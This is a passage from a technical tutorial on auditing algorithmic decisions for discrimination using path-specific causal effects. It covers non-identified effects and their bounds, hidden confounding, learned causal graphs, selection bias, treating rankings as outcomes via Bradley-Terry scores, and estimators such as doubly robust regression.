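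Now let Z₂ respond to c+ while S still receives Z₁ under c−. In the first model, everybody has Z₁ = 1 in one of the two worlds, so S always equals 1 and the effect is 1/6. In the second, people of type 3 have Z₁ = 0 in both worlds and their S still depends on the coin, so the probability that S = 1 stays at 5/6 and the effect is zero. An auditor with unlimited data who could run any experiment still could not tell which answer was right.

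This problem never arises for the direct effect, because the arrow C → S has no intermediate variable from which another path could branch off. It doesn't arise in linear models either, because only the averages of Z₁ matter in them.

For indirect discrimination, whether there is a recanting witness depends on the rule for labelling paths. Zhang and colleagues disallow every path through postcode. If postcode affects experience, both onward routes from postcode carry c+ and the effect of 5.0 points is identified. If experience affects postcode, experience is a recanting witness, because the path from experience through postcode to the score is disallowed while the arrow from experience to the score is allowed. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' sceptical view, there is a recanting witness when postcode affects experience, but not when experience affects postcode.

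Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the discrimination without measuring it. The data owner deletes the arrows that carry the disallowed paths from the witness into the decision. This may also discard legitimate information carried by the variables at the end of those arrows.

### Bounds on an effect that is not identified

Even when the data do not determine an effect, they often limit it to a range. In the earlier example where postcode affects experience, suppose the employer gives 10 extra points to experienced applicants from affluent areas. We want the effect along group → postcode → experience → score. Because postcode is the witness, we need to know j, the share of people who would live in an affluent area whichever group they belonged to.

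We know that 30% of people would live in an affluent area as members of c− and 80% would as members of c+. These shares add up to 110%, so the share who would live there in both cases, j, is at least 10% and at most 30%. Experience adds 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 points, and the extra points change by 2j − 0.6. The effect is therefore 1.4 + 2j, which lies between 1.6 and 2.0 points. If we assumed that nobody would leave an affluent area by becoming a member of c+, j would be 30% and the effect exactly 2.0.

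An interventional effect that draws postcode and experience separately would be 2.3 points, which is outside this range. Drawing them separately removes the tendency of people in affluent areas to have more experience, so a different number of applicants get the extra points. Interventional effects are easier to identify, but they can't replace the original quantity.

*Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2018) derives upper and lower bounds for indirect discrimination when it is not identified. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how to make such bounds as narrow as the data permit. The method sorts people by how a variable would respond to its parents. For a yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no parent, there are four types of people: those whose value is always yes, always no, the same as the parent's, or the opposite. The share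 of each type is unknown, but the observed distribution and the path-specific effect are both linear functions of these shares, so a computer can search for the shares that make the effect as small or as large as possible while still reproducing the data.

In one test on simulated data, the true effect was 0.179. The 2018 method gave bounds of −0.26 and 0.27, and the new one gave 0.177 and 0.184. With a threshold of τ = 0.1, the older bounds leave the question open, while the newer ones establish discrimination. Wu and colleagues propose a rule with three possible verdicts:

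- The decision is fair if both bounds lie between −τ and τ.
- It is discriminatory if both bounds lie above τ or both lie below −τ.
- Otherwise the data cannot settle the matter.

The narrow bounds depended on having no hidden common causes. In another simulation, Wu and colleagues allowed for a hidden common cause and calculated effects for people with particular traits. Every pair of bounds was 1.0 apart and included zero. One pair ran from −0.45 to 0.55 around a true value of 0.15. The computation required also grows quickly, because a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents already has 256 types.

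Some quantities can only be bounded, even when every average effect is identified. Yan and colleagues study one of these, the share of people whom a change makes worse off along each path. In their example, the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path restores what they lost. For the other half, the direct path helps people and the indirect path then harms them. Each path therefore harms half the population, although the total change harms nobody. Because calculating the share means comparing two outcomes for the same person, even a randomised trial gives only a range, though information about people's other traits can narrow it.

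### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

Allowing for any hidden common cause whatever is often too pessimistic to be useful. In a sensitivity analysis, one instead sets a limit on its strength and works out how far the effect could then move. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, developed such an analysis for direct, indirect and spurious effects. The limit is a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1. For two groups and a hidden trait u, and with measured confounders held fixed, their condition amounts to

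1/Γ ≤ odds(c+ | u) / odds(c+) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the hidden trait is unrelated to group membership and cannot be a common cause. If Γ is 2, learning someone's trait could at most double or halve the odds that they belong to c+.

Suppose the groups in the original employer example are equally large, the scoring formula is known, and family wealth may influence both group membership and postcode. With Γ = 2, the share of people who would live in affluent areas as members of c+ could be from 70% to 85%, instead of exactly 80%. For c−, it could be from 22.5% to 45%, instead of 30%. An affluent postcode earns 6 points when the direct arrow carries c−, so the postcode effect lies between 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 and 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 points. The effect could be zero only if Γ were at least 3.5.

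This is more informative than a warning that hidden factors may exist, because a critic who thinks the postcode effect is spurious has to name something that shifts the odds of group membership by a factor of 3.5. But Γ can't be estimated from the data. It comes from knowledge of the field or from rules of thumb, as Schröder and colleagues explain, so the two sides in a dispute are likely to argue for different values.

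Attempts to build a fair model can also fail if they ignore hidden causes. Schröder and colleagues simulated data with a hidden common cause of the protected attribute and the outcome. A model trained to remove all three effects, assuming there was no hidden cause, still had an average direct effect of 0.05 to 0.06. When they trained the model against the worst case their bounds allowed, the average direct effect fell to between 0.00 and 0.01.

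### Graphs learned from data

Many auditors have no agreed causal graph and use an algorithm to find a candidate. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if the two variables are independent when certain others are held fixed, and then adds arrowheads where the pattern of independence permits only one direction. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the Adult income data after reducing every attribute to two values and sorting the attributes into three tiers by time, so that, for instance, occupation could not cause sex.

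Independence tests may be unable to determine the direction of an arrow that matters to an audit. Suppose group membership affects both postcode and experience, and one of these also affects the other. All three variables are then connected, so the tests cannot delete any of the lines between them, and the data fit an arrow from postcode to experience as well as the reverse. The arrow's direction can determine whether an effect counts as discrimination and whether it is identified at all.

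Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tested how much the choice of graph matters. They used records of 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. A medical expert helped them draw a reference graph with 27 connections, and they compared it with the output of four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Connections found | Connections missed | False connections |
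|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 20 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 20 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 17 | 3 |

The best algorithm thus recovered 37% of the connections and the worst 22%, even though the comparison ignored the direction of the arrows.

Nagesh and colleagues then calculated the effects of sex on death with the expert's graph and with the one from FCI, an algorithm designed to allow for hidden common causes. The direct effect changed from −6.9% with the expert's graph to +3.2% with the FCI graph, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These reversals are weak evidence because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 percentage points. The change in the variables' roles is stronger evidence. Under the FCI graph, the only remaining mediator was the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Every other variable that had carried an indirect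 effect now carried a spurious one.

The study cannot show which graph is closer to the truth, because the reference graph came from a single expert and the medical literature, and it contains loops, which causal graphs are not supposed to have. Hiring and lending datasets are often much larger, which should help the algorithms, but *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found that the performance of PC, GES and a third algorithm varied considerably with the dataset.

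It is also hard to test how well such algorithms work in fairness audits generally, because no real dataset comes with a known true graph for sensitive attributes, as Zanna and Sano (2025) point out in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*. They therefore built an artificial dataset based on Adult, with mislabelled entries and a hidden variable that stands for social privilege. On it, methods that also consult a language model about likely causes were competitive with or better than purely statistical ones at recovering paths such as sex → education → income. A language model may do well on this test partly because people find the same links plausible, but those links may not hold in a particular company's data.

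A more cautious approach is to consider every graph compatible with the data. Rho and colleagues use FCI to find these graphs, discard those that contradict what is known about the subject, and estimate the range of the effect under each of the rest. When they applied this method to COMPAS, they found a spurious effect that raised the scores of African-American defendants and a direct effect that lowered the scores of older defendants.

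Rho and colleagues pool the results from all the graphs and can trim the extremes to get, say, a 95% interval. Each graph contributes equally, however plausible it is. If forty graphs remain, each supplies 2.5% of the results, so the trimming could remove every result from the correct graph. When a finding of discrimination depends on the graph, an auditor should report the range for each graph separately.

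### Data on applicants only

An employer's records cover only people who applied, and the decision to apply may depend on both group membership and qualifications. Suppose half of each group has relevant experience, so group has no effect on it. Everyone with experience applies. Of those without it, half of c+ apply but only a quarter of c−, perhaps because they expect to be turned down. Two-thirds of the applicants from c+ then have experience, compared with four-fifths of those from c−. If experience is worth 20 points, the formula gives an effect of −2.7 points through experience, when the true effect is zero.

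Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that the usual method relies on strong assumptions. Researchers have often used American law-school data to ask how a man's grades would differ had he been born female. The standard models imply that the men in the data, if born female, would look just like the women in the data, so they would all still have gone to college and taken the entrance test. But in the 1950s, most of them would probably not have gone to college if born female.

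The error can also harm the people the method is meant to protect. Fawkes and colleagues imagine an applicant whose disability halves the time she can study, but who still earns the grades to apply. Without the disability, she would probably have been an outstanding applicant, but the standard model predicts that she would have been an average one.

To trust such a model, Fawkes and colleagues argue, one has to defend one of three claims:

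- The data cover the whole population, as a census does.
- Selection into the data does not depend on the protected attribute and the other traits in a way that links them, as when researchers sample people at random.
- Selection does depend on them, but the resulting distortions cancel out exactly.

The last condition is hard to believe without a special reason. For race, even full coverage would not be enough, because a child's race at birth is already correlated with the parents' education, wealth and neighbourhood.

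Fawkes and colleagues also derived a test that can reject the standard models but not confirm them. The Adult dataset includes only people from a census who meet certain conditions, such as working more than zero hours. A woman who meets the conditions is certain to be included. Because the dataset contains far fewer women than men, the standard model would require her male counterpart to have a probability of inclusion of about 2, which is impossible. The path-specific effects that Nabi and Shpitser estimated from these data are therefore not guaranteed to be identified.

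An auditor who wants to know how sex shapes careers in society needs data on people who never applied. But an auditor who only wants to know whether a scoring formula treats applicants differently because of their sex can average the direct effect over the applicants alone.

### Inputs that the auditor cannot see

If an auditor's data lack a mediator, the effect through that mediator is wrongly attributed to another path. Suppose the employer in the original example sees postcodes and the auditor does not. Comparing applicants with equal experience, the auditor would find that members of c+ score 8.6 points higher and would report this as the direct effect. The true direct effect is 4.6 points, and the other 4.0 come from postcodes. If the auditor had postcodes but not experience, the apparent direct effect would be 6.6 points, and an employer accused on that basis could fairly object that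 2.0 of them come from experience, a legitimate qualification.

Missing data are almost unavoidable when people make the decisions, because a recruiter may respond to an accent or a handshake that no file records. Commercial scoring systems can be just as difficult to analyze. Rho and colleagues note that outsiders usually see only a system's output, not its inputs.

Auditing becomes much easier when a program computes the score and the auditor has every input. The score for a given group, postcode and experience is then a fixed number, so it is independent of anything that would have happened had the applicant belonged to another group. No hidden trait can affect both a mediator and the score except through the recorded inputs. The auditor can therefore measure the direct effect by changing only the group entry in the files of c− applicants. Yu and colleagues come close to this situation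 in their tests of résumé screeners, because they know the full text of every résumé they submit.

Schröder and colleagues use the same advantage in their sensitivity analysis. Because they know the model's prediction for every combination of inputs, they only have to bound the part of the formula that describes the mediators. That part remains uncertain for indirect effects, since they cannot tell from the program whether group membership caused a difference in postcodes or experience.

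A recorded input can also be someone's opinion, such as an interviewer's mark. If interviewers mark down members of c− and the program uses only the marks, the program's direct effect is zero, even though the applicants have suffered direct discrimination. To detect it, the auditor has to treat the interview mark as a separate decision and find out what the interviewers knew.

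## Putting a ranking into a causal graph

An auditor who has a program's scores can put them at the end of a causal graph like any other variable. But outsiders often see only the final order. They can use each candidate's position in place of the score, but positions do not behave like ordinary outcomes.

For example, suppose six people apply for a job, and the employer marks their applications, adds 10 points for members of c+ and ranks everyone by the total.

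| Candidate | Group | Mark | Total | Position | Position without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | c+ | 64 | 74 | 1 | 3 |
| v2 | c− | 71 | 71 | 2 | 1 |
| v3 | c+ | 58 | 68 | 3 | 5 |
| v4 | c− | 66 | 66 | 4 | 2 |
| v5 | c+ | 52 | 62 | 5 | 6 |
| v6 | c− | 60 | 60 | 6 | 4 |

### Why positions are not ordinary outcomes

Six candidates fill positions 1 through 6 once each, so their average position is 3.5 however the employer ranks them. Moving everyone from c− to c+ would not change that average, so the total effect measured in positions is always zero, even for an employer who normally ranks by race alone.

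A candidate's position also depends on how the employer treats the other candidates. If v6 alone received the bonus, v6 would rise to third place, and v3, v4 and v5 would each drop one place although nothing about them had changed. Most causal methods rule this out by assuming that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment others receive. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists this assumption, called "no interference", among the basic assumptions of the field.

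Wu and colleagues object to using positions in the graph because different people's positions are correlated, whereas earlier causal methods treated each person's decision as a separate random variable. The correlation by itself is a minor problem in a large pool. In a random order of n people, the correlation between two people's positions is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 for six candidates but only −0.001 for a thousand. Interference does not shrink in the same way, because a bonus for half the pool still pushes the other half down the ranking.

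Positions can be used as outcomes if the experimenter varies what the rankers see and compares the rankers. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) defines effects on an item's mean rank for this kind of study, in which each treated unit is a person who produces a whole ranking. For example, a firm could show half its recruiters a list with one candidate's name changed and compare that candidate's average position between the two halves. Each recruiter's ranking would depend only on the list that recruiter saw. An auditor who has only one finished ranking cannot make this comparison.

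### From an order to scores

Wu and colleagues replace positions with a continuous score, which they reconstruct using the Bradley-Terry model. This model rates players from the results of their games. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. Each player i has a score sᵢ, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

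pᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

or equivalently

sᵢ − sⱼ = log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) )

So the difference is the logarithm of the odds that i beats j. Players with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

To apply the model to a ranking, Wu and colleagues treat it as a tournament in which each candidate has played everyone else once and beaten everyone further down. Six candidates make 15 games, and a thousand make 499,500. The best scores are those that make the observed results most probable, which means minimising

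L = − Σ log pᵢⱼ, over all pairs in which i is ranked above j

A computer does this by gradient descent, adjusting the scores repeatedly in whatever direction reduces L fastest.

### The graph and its formulas

Wu and colleagues build the graph once each person has a score. They assume that every attribute other than the score is categorical, that nothing in the graph causes C, and that the score causes nothing else in the graph.

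1. The PC algorithm proposes the arrows. Because the graph mixes categories with a continuous score, it needs different tests of independence: a chi-square test for categories, partial correlation for continuous variables, and a likelihood-ratio test for a mixture.
2. Each categorical attribute gets a table of probabilities, one row for each combination of its parents' values.
3. The score gets a separate normal distribution for each combination of group c and profile **q**, where **q** again means the values of everything other than C that feeds directly into the score:

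S | c, **q** ~ N( μ(c, **q**), σ²(c, **q**) )

The effects then become weighted sums of the means μ, by the same formulas as for a recorded score. For the total effect, one weights each group's means by that group's own mix of profiles and subtracts. For the direct effect, one compares the two groups' means for the same profile and weights by the profiles of c−. For the indirect effect, the means stay at those of c− and the mix of profiles changes:

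indirect effect = Σ μ(c−, **q**) · [ P_π(**q**) − P(**q** | c−) ]

P_π(**q**) is how common profile **q** would be if c+ took effect only along the arrows that begin a path through a disallowed mediator. If every mediated path is disallowed, P_π(**q**) is P(**q** | c+).

All three formulas use only the means, so the normal distribution does not affect them. Its shape matters when a cut-off turns scores into decisions.

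### The German Credit test

Wu and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 attributes. Because the sample is small, they kept eight: age, dependants, loan duration, housing, job, property, purpose of the loan and length of residence. Age was the protected attribute, and housing was the disallowed mediator.

They ranked the applicants in three ways: by the equally weighted sum of all eight attributes, by the same sum without age, and by the amount of credit, which is not one of the eight. They then reconstructed scores from each ranking. Because the effects can be any size, they divided each effect by the average score of c+ and counted a result above 0.05 as discrimination.

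For comparison, they ran four measures based on statistical parity. Three, rRD, rND and rKL, compare a group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole pool. They give more weight to the top of the list and run from 0 (most fair) to 1. The fourth, FairCon, requires a minimum number of protected candidates in every top portion and identifies where the ranking first falls short.

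| Ranking | Direct | Indirect | rRD | rND | rKL | FairCon fails at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with age | 0.231 | 0.055 | 0.590 | 0.440 | 0.204 | 3rd place |
| Sum without age | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 5th place |
| Credit amount | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 20th place |

The path-based results match how Wu and colleagues built the first two rankings. The method found direct discrimination only where the sum included age, and indirect discrimination in both sums, which include housing. The parity measures rRD, rND and rKL cannot separate direct from indirect discrimination. At the same 0.05 limit, all three flag the first ranking, but only rRD and rND flag the other two. Wu and colleagues chose that limit for the parity measures because none had been proposed for them.

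The text and table of the published article disagree about the ranking by credit amount. According to the text, rKL detects discrimination and rRD does not, but the table shows the reverse. The preprint by Wu and colleagues gives 0.008 for rRD and 0.109 for rKL, which matches the text. In both versions, two of the three measures exceed 0.05.

Wu and colleagues conclude that parity measures can mislead. The second ranking supports this, since an auditor could not learn from a parity measure that the employer had ignored age. The ranking by credit amount is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the right answer for that ranking. Older and younger applicants may well be unevenly spread through the list because they want loans for different purposes, in which case both kinds of measure are accurate but measure different things.

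The agreement on the two sums is also less precise than it looks. The second sum does not use age, so its true direct effect is zero and the measured 0.026 is error, about half the limit. The two findings of indirect discrimination, 0.055 and 0.061, exceed the limit by less than that error. The test also shows only whether the method detects an effect, not whether it gets the size right. Wu and colleagues had the original sums and credit amounts, so they could have compared the effects on those with the effects on the reconstructed scores, but they do not report doing so.

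### Scores that never settle

For a single complete order, the Bradley-Terry model has no best set of scores, because stretching the scores always improves the fit. Suppose the six candidates' scores are equally spaced. The product of the 15 pairwise probabilities is 0.10 with 1 point between neighbours, 0.49 with 2 points, and 0.97 with 5 points. It approaches 1 as the spacing grows but never reaches it.

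Newman's general condition for a best fit is that, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game, we can get from every player to every other by following arrows. In a complete order all arrows point down the list, so no path leads from a lower player to a higher one. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states a similar requirement, that no item or group of items should overwhelm the others, but in a ranking every top group overwhelms the rest.

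Wu and colleagues justify the fitting step by citing a proof that L is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. The proof comes from *Ranking Optimization with Constraints*, a paper on search engines by Wu, Xu and colleagues (a different Wu). Convexity rules out false minima, but it does not guarantee that a minimum exists. For example, e^(−x) is convex but keeps falling as x grows, without reaching a minimum.

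The scores therefore depend on when the computation stops, or on a penalty that keeps them small. The article by Wu and colleagues does not specify a penalty, starting values or a stopping rule. The lead author's dissertation, *Achieving Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wu, 2020), repeats the method without adding them. Reproducing the figures would require taking these settings from the code released with the article. The algorithm in *Ranking Optimization with Constraints* starts from random scores and stops once further steps make little difference.

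#### Where the fitting leads

Theory predicts the relative sizes of the scores if the fitting continues. Bradley-Terry is a special case of logistic regression (*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) found that when logistic regression can fit the data perfectly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle very slowly on the solution with the largest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the scale diverging while the direction converges.

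For a complete order, the largest-margin solution is the smallest set of scores that keeps all neighbours at least a fixed distance apart, and those scores are equally spaced. The reconstructed score is therefore the candidate's position multiplied by a number that depends on how long gradient descent ran. Stopping early does not help much, because if all scores start equal, the first step also produces equally spaced scores.

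Equal spacing discards information the ranker may have had. If three applicants want to borrow 10,000, 4,000 and 3,990 euros, a ranking by credit amount spaces them one position apart. Candidates who tie on the original score also get different reconstructed scores, because each has a separate position.

#### Adding a penalty

Newman proposes a remedy that gives finite scores. Before seeing any results, we assume that a player's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving every player one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent. The six candidates' fitted scores are then about 1.8, 1.0, 0.3, −0.3, −1.0 and −1.8, which are still nearly equally spaced. The average score for c+ is 0.74 points higher than for c−.

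However, the strength of this assumption is a choice. If each extra game counts for only a tenth as much, the difference between the groups grows to about 2.2 points. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) found that the order produced by a similar penalised fit hardly depends on the size of the penalty. But an auditor already has the order and needs the distances, which do depend on the penalty.

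Replacing Bradley-Terry with another common model would not necessarily solve the problem. Wu and colleagues mention the Plackett-Luce model, which fills first place, then second, and so on, but it can also make a single order ever more probable. If several recruiters rank the same candidates and disagree enough that the arrows between winners and losers run both ways, the best fit is finite. The distances between scores then reflect how often the recruiters disagreed.

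### Scores without a zero

Even when a best fit exists, the model determines only the differences between scores. Adding 10 points to everybody's score leaves every probability unchanged. It also leaves the direct and indirect effects unchanged, because they are differences, but Wu and colleagues divide these effects by the average score of c+, which does change.

The six candidates have scores 1 point apart, and the group averages differ by 1 point. If we centre the scores on zero, c+ has an average of 0.5 and the ratio is 2. Adding 10 points to every centred score makes the ratio 1/10.5, or 0.095, and adding 100 makes it 0.01. All three versions fit the order equally well, but only the first two exceed the limit of 0.05.

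Centring on zero makes the ratio useless, because the average for c+ then equals the difference between the groups multiplied by the share of people in c−. With two groups of equal size, the ratio of the difference to that average is always 2, whether the ranking favours c+ slightly, favours c+ completely or favours c−.

Gradient descent does not resolve this either. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the average score does not change. If the scores start at random values, the zero point of the scale is also random. This was harmless in *Ranking Optimization with Constraints*, which needed only the order of the results.

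The figures of 0.231 and 0.055 therefore have no fixed meaning as percentages. Their ratio is more informative, because Wu and colleagues divided both by the same average. The direct effect was 4.2 times the indirect effect when the sum included age, and 0.4 times when it did not. Neither ratio would change if one added the same number to every score or multiplied every score by the same positive number.

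### Other outcomes for the end of the graph

If the ranker recorded a score, an auditor should use it, as Yang and colleagues do in CIF-Rank. A score shows how far apart candidates are, which a ranking alone does not, and each candidate's score usually depends only on that candidate's file. The scale may still be arbitrary. An employer who squared all the totals would produce the same ranking but very different effects on the score.

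Accurate group averages also do not guarantee that individuals are ranked correctly. In *Rank-Preserving Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Mediators*, Boustani and Bothmann (2026) show that methods can close the gap between groups and still rank individuals unfairly if they adjust the outcome without modelling mediators that auditors rarely observe, such as preparation or skill. Their method infers these mediators from related data, and preliminary simulations and a law-school study suggest that it reconstructs individual outcomes better.

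#### Selection

Candidates often care less about their score than about whether they get the job. Wu and colleagues derive the effect on selection from the normal distributions of the scores. If σ is the same for every profile, θ is the cut-off and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, then

direct effect on selection = Σ [ Φ( (μ(c+, **q**) − θ)/σ ) − Φ( (μ(c−, **q**) − θ)/σ ) ] · P(**q** | c−)

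The result depends heavily on the cut-off. In the original employer example, the direct effect is 4.6 points. If scores vary around each profile's average with a standard deviation of 10 and the cut-off is 60, treating c− applicants as members of c+ would raise their selection rate from 54.3% to 65.3%. With a cut-off of 85, it would rise from 5.1% to 10.7%. The increase in percentage points is about twice as large at the lower cut-off, but the bias reduces c− applicants' chances proportionally more at the higher one, by about half.

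Wu and colleagues prove that if the cut-off is above every profile's average score, a small enough direct effect on the score keeps the direct effect on selection below any chosen threshold. A simpler limit follows because the height of the normal curve never exceeds 0.4/σ. If membership of c+ never lowers a profile's average score, the direct effect on selection is at most 0.4 times the direct effect on the score, divided by σ. For the employer, that is 0.4 × 4.6/10, or about 18 percentage points, at any cut-off. These results assume that scores are roughly normal within each profile. An auditor who reconstructed equally spaced scores from an order should check this first, because those scores are spread evenly over the whole pool.

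#### Rivals and attention

Another possible outcome is the chance of outranking a randomly chosen rival. It has a fixed scale from 0 to 1 and requires only the order. It is also close to what a Bradley-Terry score means, since Newman shows that a suitably normalised score is the log-odds of beating an average opponent. In the six-person example, members of c− outrank members of c+ in 3 of the 9 possible pairs, and would do so in 8 without the bonus. The drawback is that moving from 900th to 800th place counts as much as moving from 101st to first. Auditors can also test an order for bias without any causal score, as Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) do in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*.

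Recruiters on a job platform read from the top and stop when they have seen enough, so the best outcome to use may be exposure, the attention that a position receives. Zehlike and colleagues describe a common discount for lower positions, which gives position i the weight 1/log₂(i + 1), so first place has a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and sixth place 0.36. The base of the logarithm comes from observation, so an auditor should estimate the weights from how recruiters on that platform behave.

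### Changing one candidate or the whole group

For any outcome that depends on position, the effect the bonus would have had on members of c− varies with how many people receive it. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) writes a person's outcome as yᵢ(zᵢ; **z**₋ᵢ), where zᵢ is the person's own treatment and **z**₋ᵢ is everybody else's. An auditor can change zᵢ for one candidate at a time, holding **z**₋ᵢ fixed, or for all members of c− together.

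Suppose the six candidates compete for three interviews. The table gives the average gain for the three members of c−.

| Outcome | One candidate at a time | All of c− together |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 points | 10 points |
| Position | 2.3 places | 1.7 places |
| Chance of an interview | 67 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Exposure | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Chance of outranking a random member of c+ | 56 percentage points | 56 percentage points |

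The gains in position, interviews and exposure are smaller when everyone in c− receives the bonus than when only one member does, because members of c− no longer overtake one another. The difference can be very large when c− has many members. If c− made up 990 of 1,000 candidates, one of them might overtake hundreds of people if only that candidate received the bonus, but could overtake at most the 10 members of c+ if all 990 received it.

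The score is unaffected because the employer marks each application separately. A score reconstructed from the order can change, since it depends on everyone's position. The chance of outranking a member of c+ is also the same in both columns, because the comparison involves only the candidate and a rival whose treatment has not changed. That chance is therefore a good choice of measure for an auditor who has the order but no scores.

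The two kinds of change can lead to opposite outcomes for the same candidate. If the employer had treated v6 alone as a member of c+, v6 would have come third and got an interview, but if the employer had treated all six candidates alike, v6 would have come fourth and missed out. Only one interview went to the wrong person, because v3 took the place that v4 would have had. Changing one candidate at a time, however, suggests that the bonus deprived both v4 and v6 of an interview.

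For an individual complaint, changing one file matches the legal test more closely, because the test depends on how the employer would have treated this person if her group had been different. For an audit of the ranker, the auditor should change the whole group, since the employer would have to stop using the bonus for everyone. Yang and colleagues' method changes the whole group by scoring all candidates as members of one group. An auditor who adds up the results of individual changes will count more lost places than were available.

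## Estimating the effects and their uncertainty

An identifying formula describes a whole population, but an auditor has records of a limited number of people. Suppose the auditor of the original employer has 200 past applications, 100 from each group. The auditor wants the average score that c− applicants would have received if the employer had scored them as members of c+:

ψ = E[S(c+, R(c−), X(c−))] = Σ μ(c+, **q**) · P(**q** | c−)

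The true value is 66.4, and subtracting the c− average of 61.8 gives the direct effect of 4.6 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the shares and averages in the sample match those in the population exactly.

| Postcode | Experience | c− applicants | c+ applicants | Average c+ score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | No | 35 | 8 | 54 | 4.38 |
| Elsewhere | Yes | 35 | 12 | 74 | 2.92 |
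| Affluent | No | 15 | 32 | 62 | 0.47 |
| Affluent | Yes | 15 | 48 | 82 | 0.31 |

### Counting, regression and weighting

The plug-in estimator replaces each term of the formula with its counterpart in the sample. Here it averages the four c+ scores, weighted by the proportions found in c−: (35 × 54 + 35 × 74 + 15 × 62 + 15 × 82) / 100 = 66.4. Wu and colleagues used sums of this kind for German Credit. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) describes an Amazon software package that does the same for every combination of mediators and confounders in a dataset.

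Counting works badly when there are many mediators, because each additional yes-or-no mediator doubles the number of profiles. Ten such mediators give 1,024 profiles, most of which would be empty in a sample of 200.

A regression can fill in the gaps. The auditor fits an equation to the 100 c+ applicants (here, 54 + 8r + 20x), applies it to each c− applicant and averages the predictions. The result is again 66.4, but only because the equation has the right form. If the auditor instead fitted one equation to both groups without an interaction between group and postcode, the estimated direct effect would be about 5.2 points rather than 4.6.

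Weighting needs no model of the score. The auditor averages the actual scores of c+ applicants, giving each a weight that makes the group resemble c−:

w(**q**) = P(**q** | c−) / P(**q** | c+)

With groups of equal size, this weight is the odds that someone with profile **q** belongs to c−. The auditor can therefore estimate the weights with any model that predicts group from profile. But a few people can dominate the result. In the example, the 20 c+ applicants from outside the affluent areas receive 70% of the total weight, and the weighted average is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 37 scores.

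### Combining regression with weights

The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct it. With hats for fitted quantities,

ψ̂ = average over c− of μ̂(c+, **q**) + average over c+ of ŵ(**q**) · [S − μ̂(c+, **q**)]

The second term measures how far the regression misses the actual scores of c+ applicants, after weighting them to resemble c−.

Suppose the regression ignores postcode. It predicts 60.4 for c+ applicants without experience and 80.4 for those with it, which gives an estimate of 70.4 for c−, 4.0 points too high. Actual scores for c+ applicants are 6.4 points below the predictions for those outside the affluent areas and 1.6 points above for those inside. The correct weights put 70% of the total weight on applicants outside these areas, so the correction is 0.7 × (−6.4) + 0.3 × 1.6 = −4.0, which brings the estimate back to 66.4.

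If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the misses average zero within every profile, so the weights do no harm. If both ignore postcode, however, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 70.4. In general,

error = average over c+ of (ŵ − w) · (μ − μ̂)

Because the two errors multiply, the estimate also improves when both models are only partly right. If the regression captured half the value of an affluent postcode and the weights closed half the gap in postcodes, the final error would be 1.0 point, a quarter of 4.0.

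Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2024), in *Unified Covariate Adjustment for Causal Inference*, prove a result of this form for a broad class of causal quantities, including nested counterfactuals. The errors of flexible machine-learning methods often shrink slowly as the sample grows. If each model's error only halves when the sample grows sixteenfold, the product of the two errors falls to a quarter, as the error of an ordinary average does. But neither model can correct for a mediator that is missing from the data, since both would omit it.

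#### Why the sample is split

A flexible model partly memorises the scores it learns from. In the extreme case it would reproduce every c+ score exactly, so all the misses would be zero and the weights would correct nothing, even if the model predicted new cases badly. Jung and colleagues therefore divide the sample into several parts. They fit the regressions and weights on all parts but one, calculate the estimate on the part left out, repeat this for each part and average the results.

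#### Longer chains

When different mediators receive different values of C, the estimator needs a chain of regressions. Suppose the auditor wants the average score if the direct arrow and the arrow to postcode carry c+ but the arrow to experience carries c−. Working backwards from the score:

1. Fit the score on group, postcode and experience, and predict it for members of c+. This gives 54 + 8r + 20x.
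2. Among c− applicants, fit those predictions on postcode alone. Half of them have experience, so this gives 64 + 8r.
3. Average the result over the postcodes of c+ applicants, 80% of whom live in affluent areas. This gives 70.4.

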